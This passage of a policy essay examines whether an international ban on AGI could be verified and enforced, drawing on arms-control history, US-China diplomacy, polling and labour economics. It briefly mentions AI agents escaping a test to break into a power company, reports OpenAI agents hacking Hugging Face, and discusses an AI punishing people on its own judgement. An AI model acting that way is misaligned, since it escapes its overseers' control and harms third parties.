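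A treaty couldn't make such an attack legal, because the UN Charter overrides other agreements and a treaty can't take away the rights of countries that never signed it. The Security Council could authorise an attack, but China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto and could block one against themselves.

An air strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the promise not to retaliate would probably do little to prevent retaliation. A cyberattack would be less provocative, but it could shut down hospitals that used the same data centre. Neither would destroy technical knowledge or copies of the model weights stored elsewhere. After the attack on its Osirak reactor, Iraq moved to a larger, secret uranium programme.

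The attacker might also be wrong about the target. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which officials suspected of involvement in chemical weapons. The factory made medicines, and the evidence against it later looked weak. An attacker could make the same mistake with a data centre, since legal and illegal ones look alike from the air.

### Deterrence without an agreement

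In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect threats of sabotage to restrain governments with or without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each great power would know that if it raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* lists deterrence as one of three parts of the plan, with nonproliferation and competitiveness.

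The argument depends on a forecast that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate this forecast in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) summarises it as a prediction that countries would begin with cyberattacks on data centres and might go as far as striking chips and power supplies.

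MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the threat as a ladder of attacks, from small and secret to large and open. Starting with small attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker learn what works. But the largest include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. These punish the country for the project instead of making the project fail, which calls for a different kind of threat. MIRI also notes that the gains from superintelligence are hard to estimate. In the model above, nobody can tell whether L is large enough without some idea of G.

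Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a government can tell when missiles have hit its cities. AI improves gradually, often in secret, and no single training run is clearly the last chance to act. A government may therefore act too late, or start a war over a harmless system. A treaty would help because both sides would have agreed in advance on a limit, such as 10^24 FLOP.

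The draft treaty is also meant to rely on fear of a common danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies and calls this a better model than nonproliferation agreements. The alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany shows how quickly rivals can work together when they agree on the danger, but it broke down within a few years of victory. In an AI alliance, the likeliest enemy would be another member, which makes trust even harder.

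*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that a future superintelligence could enforce an AI agreement. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking the agreement should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence would probably learn of this from its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it might punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Building a superintelligence that didn't care about fairness would be foolish with or without an agreement.

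If the punishment is twice the gain, a one-in-three chance that the AI would carry it out is enough to cancel the benefit of cheating. But Manheim concedes that a developer might build a system that follows its owner's wishes and ignores everyone else's agreements. Manheim thinks this would be disastrous for the owner too. A government that started a secret project would surely try to build such a system, and an obedient AGI well short of superintelligence might not be disastrous for it. The proposal also asks developers to welcome an AI that punishes people on its own judgement, which many safety researchers would want to avoid. The public statement would be easy to make, but a ban shouldn't depend on it.

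### What missile inspections achieved

Past agreements give better evidence about governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that found useful lessons in each but no complete model. It also quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks preparation could reduce the problems of checking compliance with an AI treaty to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control".

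American and Soviet inspections are the best reason for optimism. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched. Carnegie Endowment (2007) quotes a description of the on-site checks as having "unparalleled intrusiveness". The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their missiles and bombers.

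AI resembles this case in that two rivals lead, and inspectors could count chips as they once counted missiles. Unlike missiles, however, chips can switch within hours from running a legal chatbot to training an illegal model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while no equivalent test exists for an AI system's harmful effects before they appear.

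The INF Treaty also shows what can happen once a country finds a violation. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew after five years of argument. According to JIIA, a Japanese research institute, American officials also pointed to the missiles of China, which had never joined the treaty. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. Five years would be far too long to argue about an illegal training run. A two-country AI treaty could also come under the same strain if a third country began to catch up.

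Negotiators have sometimes dealt with weak verification by banning less. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that a later comprehensive ban, which would allow on-site inspections, isn't on track to take effect.

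The equivalent for AI would be to ban only very large training runs and allow small experiments. That would be easier to check, but better algorithms often come from small experiments.

### Cheating from inside a treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and its inspectorate is far larger than anything that exists for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since several countries also decided not to build a bomb because of their alliances with the United States.

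Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout its secret nuclear programme. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists enriched uranium in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency approved a new protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept the protocol.

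An AI ban would start with the same weakness, because inspectors mostly see what a government declares. The IAEA can wipe a wall with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium years later. This is one of its best tools, and an AI ban would have no equivalent, because a training run leaves nothing behind once the chips are gone.

The opposite danger is that a country is attacked over weapons it doesn't have, as Iraq was. UN inspectors returned there in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding banned stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway, and found none either. Inspectors can rarely prove that something doesn't exist, and a government that has already decided to attack may not wait for them to try. Under an AI treaty, a country that had hidden nothing could face the same suspicion.

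The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a much larger scale. The convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, while its secret programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

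The programme therefore survived for about 17 years under the treaty. Research on AI algorithms is more like biological research than missile development, because a few people in an ordinary building can do important work and the same knowledge has peaceful uses. But training frontier models takes thousands of chips, which other countries can count. A ban that restricted only research, and not hardware, would probably be broken in secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention was.

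The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who also enter private factories, which makes it the closest precedent for inspecting private AI companies. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But no member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, even though the convention has allowed them since 1997 and members have accused one another of serious violations.

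A government that asks for a challenge inspection has to accuse another state publicly, may have to reveal how it got its information, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The suspect also has time to move things before the inspectors arrive. The draft AI treaty would make the problem worse by requiring both the United States and China to approve each challenge inspection. A yearly quota of short-notice visits, like the one in New START, would probably be used much more, because sending inspectors would not imply an accusation.

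Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were slow to penalise Syria for a proven breach. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its air force used sarin again in April 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days, but the convention's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Losing a vote probably matters little to a government willing to gas its own citizens, and it would probably matter little to one close to AGI.

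### Leaving and staying out

North Korea cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left it and has stayed out. It had joined in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and the following year, with help from American intelligence, the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years. It then withdrew in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions followed, but North Korea now has dozens of warheads.

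Inspectors caught North Korea cheating early, and other governments had 13 years to respond. They failed to stop it from building a bomb because the regime valued the bomb more than trade, and because a war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, in great danger. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips intact might need only months to build the banned AI.

The draft treaty requires a departing member to give up its large clusters. Since it might refuse, Scher and colleagues suggest other safeguards. Countries could build new AI chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment if its owner left the treaty. Both safeguards are stronger than a notice period because they don't rely on the departing country's goodwill. But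 neither superpower would readily let foreign governments shut down chips its economy depends on, and the third country would have to dare to confiscate American or Chinese property.

Countries that never join could also undermine the ban. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. A member might cheat by secretly moving research to a non-member, even one with few chips. Researchers who lost their jobs to the ban could emigrate to non-members, and frontier AI depends on so few people that even a small group would matter. Poorer countries may hesitate to join if they have to pay for inspections.

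The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, solved this problem better than any arms treaty. Every UN member has joined it. Countries that joined agreed not to trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply, and richer countries have paid several billion dollars into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Members have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty originally controlled.

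Some producers broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the rise came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

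AI chips are suited to the kind of trade ban used against CFCs, because so few companies make them. But a government would gain more by cheating on an AI ban. Companies had affordable substitutes for most uses of CFCs, so an illegal factory saved its owner only a little money, whereas no substitute for AGI would give a government the same power. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because instruments in other countries can pick up CFC leaks in the air, while a secret data centre emits nothing so distinctive.

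### Trying verification before a treaty

American and Soviet officials once settled an argument about verification with an experiment. For years, neither country ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty because of doubts that anyone could check its limit on underground tests. In 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviets had "likely" broken the limit. The Moscow Times (2018) recounts that the two governments agreed in 1987 that each would measure a nuclear test at the other's site. They did so in 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

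Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, draw on past cooperation to examine how far the United States and China could verify shared AI safety commitments (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026). They would first turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. They then discuss three complementary ways to check it, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These appear to correspond to human inspectors, cryptographic evidence and controls on chips and data centres.

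Shih and colleagues also consider how to develop the tools so that both countries trust them. This work may be the most practical first step, because neither government would trust a meter or chip that the other had designed alone. Shih and colleagues aren't proposing a ban on AGI, and they stress that some of the methods are immature and need testing with public authorities and companies.

A joint trial like the 1988 experiment could provide some of that testing. Each country could train a small model, keep its size secret, and let the other's inspectors estimate the computing power used from electricity readings and sampled logs. They could then compare the estimates with the true figures. Each country could also try to hide a second training run at the same site, since neither side tried to cheat during the 1988 measurements and an AI treaty would have to withstand such attempts.

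## Would the United States and China agree, and should they?

The United States and China would hold a joint trial of inspection methods only if both wanted to know whether a ban could work. As of December 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to limit what anyone may build.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

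The two leaders met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. After the Washington meeting, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

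The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. The channel also resembles an early step on the route Scher and colleagues outline, but neither government has promised to announce its large training runs.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

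Trump and Xi made one new promise in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, but elsewhere in the same interview he mentioned only "major" operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the promise, though it quotes Xi's wish for AI to remain under human control. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

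A promise about military decisions does not limit civilian AI. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before they met, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

### Paris, the UN and Manchester

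Other governments have made stronger statements but have not adopted stronger prohibitions. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. None of the Call's promises would stop a company from building AGI. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

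António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his farewell address in September to ask for "responsible pacing" of AI. On 23 November he called for the world to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to pursue it. Such a framework would probably let developers build AGI if they took enough precautions.

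The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, it would be negotiated in a group that includes both the United States and China. But Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Burnham hasn't proposed a limit on AI training.

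Nearly all these texts refer to human control. Those references might eventually justify a ban on systems that nobody can control, but not on a controllable AGI that replaced workers.

### Washington and Beijing

Bessent has given the simplest American reason for refusing to stop: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) adds that the administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself. Bessent's objection is to stopping unilaterally, so a verified Chinese promise to stop would answer it. But a country that wants a lead for its own sake would lose something by stopping, even if its rival kept every promise.

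Trump seems to hold the second view. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), describes the regulation he opposed as "globalist" rather than "robust". That version is plausible, since his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected "a globalist scheme of control". If it is right, Trump may have left more room for American rules, and less for a treaty, than the English version suggests.

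Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's public position is a little different. He urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Xi hasn't asked for a halt either. In Shenzhen he called AI an engine of growth and urged other countries to use it to upgrade their industries. His government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. China's working-age population has been shrinking for over a decade, which gives its leaders a reason to want machines that can replace workers. But they fear unrest, so a very rapid rise in unemployment might change their minds.

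A ban would stop American companies from extending their lead over China, but it would also keep China in second place, with weaker models and fewer good chips. Beijing would probably ask the United States to end its chip controls in return, and ending them could make the agreement less stable. In Gan's model, no agreement works at the original price of monitoring once the weaker country has as much computing power as the leader.

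Some Chinese experts want stricter limits than their government does. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That would restrict automated AI research, one of the fastest routes to AGI, but wouldn't forbid AI that replaces workers. Chinese researchers also helped to write the Safe AI Forum's November paper on verification. Their involvement shows that the subject isn't taboo in China, though scientists who attend such meetings may not be typical of those who advise Xi.

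### Pacing and prohibition

The frontier companies now talk openly about slowing down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has told White House officials of the "need to pace it as the models get more capable". In September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these requests amounts to a ban, and OpenAI's proposed yardstick is also a way to decide when to go further.

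Axios also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked Hugging Face. A company can evidently stop some work without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks, so the pause is weak evidence about whether it could stop for years.

The best-known request came from employees of AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and numbered 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

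That is a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) reports that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening the letter was published. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and many people had had only a few hours to sign. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate, which matters more for an agreement because they know best what could be slowed and how.

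Mowshowitz distinguishes wanting the option to slow down from wanting to slow down now, and the employees asked only for the option. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly urged the two governments to explore the idea. Supporters of a ban go further and want AGI to stay illegal until its builders meet conditions that they may never meet. Several employees have also endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, but it would be wrong to count all 1,324 as supporters of a ban.

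The two groups could work together for some time, because a government would need chip registers, inspectors and agreed tests to enforce either a speed limit on AI or a ban. They would disagree once those systems worked and a company asked permission to take the next step.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down, but support for a ban depends a lot on the question:

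- In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after mentioning an open letter from technology leaders. 69% said yes.
- Rethink Priorities' *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) put a differently worded question about a pause to 2,444 people in the same month, and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed.
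- Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.
- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 about superhuman AI. 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

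The last result comes closest to support for a ban, but it combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who never want it. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence. A newer AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), shows that the general unease has lasted, which again is support for pacing.

None of these four questions was about AI that could do most paid work. Someone might fear superhuman AI but welcome an obedient system that did their tax return, or fear for their job but not care about superhuman AI. Pollsters should ask about the two kinds of AI separately and mention the drawbacks of a ban.

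Opinion looks much more favourable to AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but that would not easily explain such a large gap. Xi faces less public pressure to stop AI than an American president does.

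### The case against a ban

The most obvious objection is that a ban would lead to avoidable deaths and economic losses. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that most new technologies do far more good than harm, so governments should allow AI development and deal with particular harms as they appear.

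Supporters of a ban reply that narrow AI would provide many of the medical benefits. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot do office work, won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. This reply is good for problems that people already know how to state, but weaker for discoveries that need a general researcher, and most of the recent progress in science has come from general models.

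How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how much a ban would reduce the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, only for illustration, that AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Then 6 million more people would die for each year of delay. With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, which would justify a delay of nearly 14 years. If a ban reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would justify a delay of about seven weeks. Castro and McLaughlin's rule of dealing with harms as they appear works for most technologies because people survive the early mistakes. The two sides disagree about whether people would survive early mistakes with AGI.

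Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks a ban is premature. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a machine "smarter than a house cat" before worrying about how to control machines much cleverer than people. He compared such worries to demanding rules for transatlantic jets in 1925. He expects today's language models to be a dead end and founded a company to pursue a different design.

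Language models still can't do some things that a cat can, such as find their way through an unfamiliar house. But Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, which is work that people are paid to do. A ban on replacing labour is therefore less premature than LeCun's comparison with cats suggests, even if he is right about how animals learn.

Aviation is also a mixed precedent for him. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". They were able to write a rule for a machine that didn't yet exist. But by 1907 aircraft were starting to look useful, and several great powers refused to renew the ban. Both sides bombed cities in the First World War. Waiting until a technology is better understood makes it easier to define but can also make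 governments less willing to give it up.

Many critics expect a ban to hand the lead to whoever cheats, and they are right about a ban that depends on trust, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme showed. Under a ban with inspections, a cheating government would have to work with hidden chips and few people, while other countries kept their existing models and could resume development. In an open race, the same government could use all its chips and hire anyone. A rival's breakthrough is therefore less likely under such a ban than in an open race, but it would be more of a surprise. A government that expects to win an open race has good reason to prefer one, unless it fears what the winner would build.

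Others worry more about the power a ban would give its enforcers than about AI. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that fear of technological catastrophe could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. The usual reply is that the nuclear inspectorate has existed since 1957 without becoming a world government. It has no army, and it needs each country's consent to enter. But the draft AI treaties would also restrict research and let members use force. And because compute limits would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, inspectors might start with a few hundred data centres and eventually need to search homes.

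That objection is difficult to answer completely, but legislators could reduce the danger by requiring a new vote before inspectors gained any further powers, and by making the agreement expire unless they renewed it. Both measures would also make the ban less effective against AI.

Finally, a ban might only postpone the race and make it faster once it resumed. If chip production continued during a pause and the world's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, it would be 1,024 times as great after five years (2^10). A company could then attempt in one step what would otherwise have taken many, with less time to notice problems.

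Chip makers would probably build much less if nobody could legally train large models, though demand for running existing ones would continue. Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If it doubled every six months, it would take about five years to rise from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with time for tests at each step. A gradual increase works only if the agreement ends by consent. If the agreement collapsed, every company would have a reason to use all its chips at once, which is another argument for capping chip production.

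### What workers stand to lose

Workers have good reason to distrust assurances that they will be fine. Losing a job can do lasting damage, as studies of men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania around 1980 show. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that these men were still earning about 25% less several years later. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) estimated that a man who lost such a job at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier. The argument about a ban should include these early deaths as well as the deaths that AI might prevent.

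Governments have also failed to reliably compensate people harmed by economic change. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that in the American regions most exposed to Chinese imports, extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of lost wages, although economists had argued that the gains from trade with China could more than pay for the losses. The main programme for workers displaced by trade lapsed in 2022 when Congress did not renew it.

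Economists disagree about whether full automation would make wages collapse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines gradually becoming able to do harder ones. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than new investment creates work for them.

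Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do all valuable work and asks what happens as computing power grows. People may still have jobs, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work:

wage = compute needed to replace an hour of work × price of compute

If a single H100, rented for $2 an hour, could do an accountant's job, employers would have little reason to pay an accountant more than that. Total output would grow enormously, but the share going to workers would approach zero. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but he assumed that AI would profitably take over under 5% of tasks in that time, so his estimate isn't a forecast of what AGI would do.

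If the problem is only lost income, redistribution is a better answer than a ban. Workers receive about 60% of income in the United States. If automation eliminated their wages and multiplied total income by g, the government could replace everything they had earned with a tax of

60% ÷ g

of the new total. That is an impossible 60% if output doesn't grow, but 30% if it doubles and 12% if it grows fivefold. A ban would protect the wages by giving up the growth that could pay for them.

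This calculation works only for a country that can tax the owners of the AI. If most of them are in California and Beijing, Kenya or the Philippines could lose its workers' export earnings and be unable to tax those owners. Redistribution between countries has never come close to the scale needed. Poorer countries therefore have a stronger economic case for a ban than the United States or China, although the two-country draft does not require their votes.

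Whoever controls the payments could also cut them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to save money, and the state's highest court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least vote, and most had jobs. If AI did the work of employees and soldiers, people would have less to bargain with, because they could not strike or refuse to serve in the army. Shares in the AI companies or a constitutional right to an income would be safer than a yearly payment, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might take those away too.

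### Taxes, licences and slower deployment

Unions have mostly asked for a say in how employers use AI, not for a ban on building it. In October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published an agenda calling for stronger bargaining rights, training, and protections against harmful uses at work. Some unions have the power to slow automation. American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts kept a ban on fully automated port equipment in their 2025 contract. But they could close the ports by striking, and most office workers don't have that kind of power.

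Taxes could slow the change for everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a government should tax robots while the workers they displace are too old to change occupation, and remove the tax as those workers retire. Their argument assumes that younger people can move into work that machines can't do, which would be false with AGI. A simpler first step is to stop taxing labour more than machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% but equipment and software at about 5%.

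Licences can keep people in particular jobs. New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol, which protects attendants' jobs at a small cost to everyone else. Legislators could likewise require a human doctor, teacher or judge. Such rules would be expensive if they covered the whole economy, and many of the protected jobs would become pointless.

| Policy | Protects income? | Protects bargaining power? | Reduces the risk of losing control? | Needs other countries? |
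|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and payments | Yes, if the government can tax the owners | No | No | Mainly to stop owners moving their profits |
| Job licences | In the licensed jobs | Partly | No | Not for local services |
| Slower deployment | For a time | For a time | A little, by leaving time to find faults | For goods and services sold across borders |
| A ban on AGI | Partly, since existing and narrow AI could still replace people | Mostly | Yes, while it holds | Yes |

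A country can protect its teachers' jobs without China's agreement, because foreign AI can't replace them unless schools adopt it. Protecting programmers is harder, because their customers can buy code from abroad. A government worried only about jobs could therefore start with taxes and rules on deployment at home, and seek agreements for the industries that compete internationally. Stopping AGI from being built at all would require both the United States and China to agree. A government would have reason to seek that mainly if it also feared losing control of AI, or feared that its citizens would lose their power over whoever owns it.
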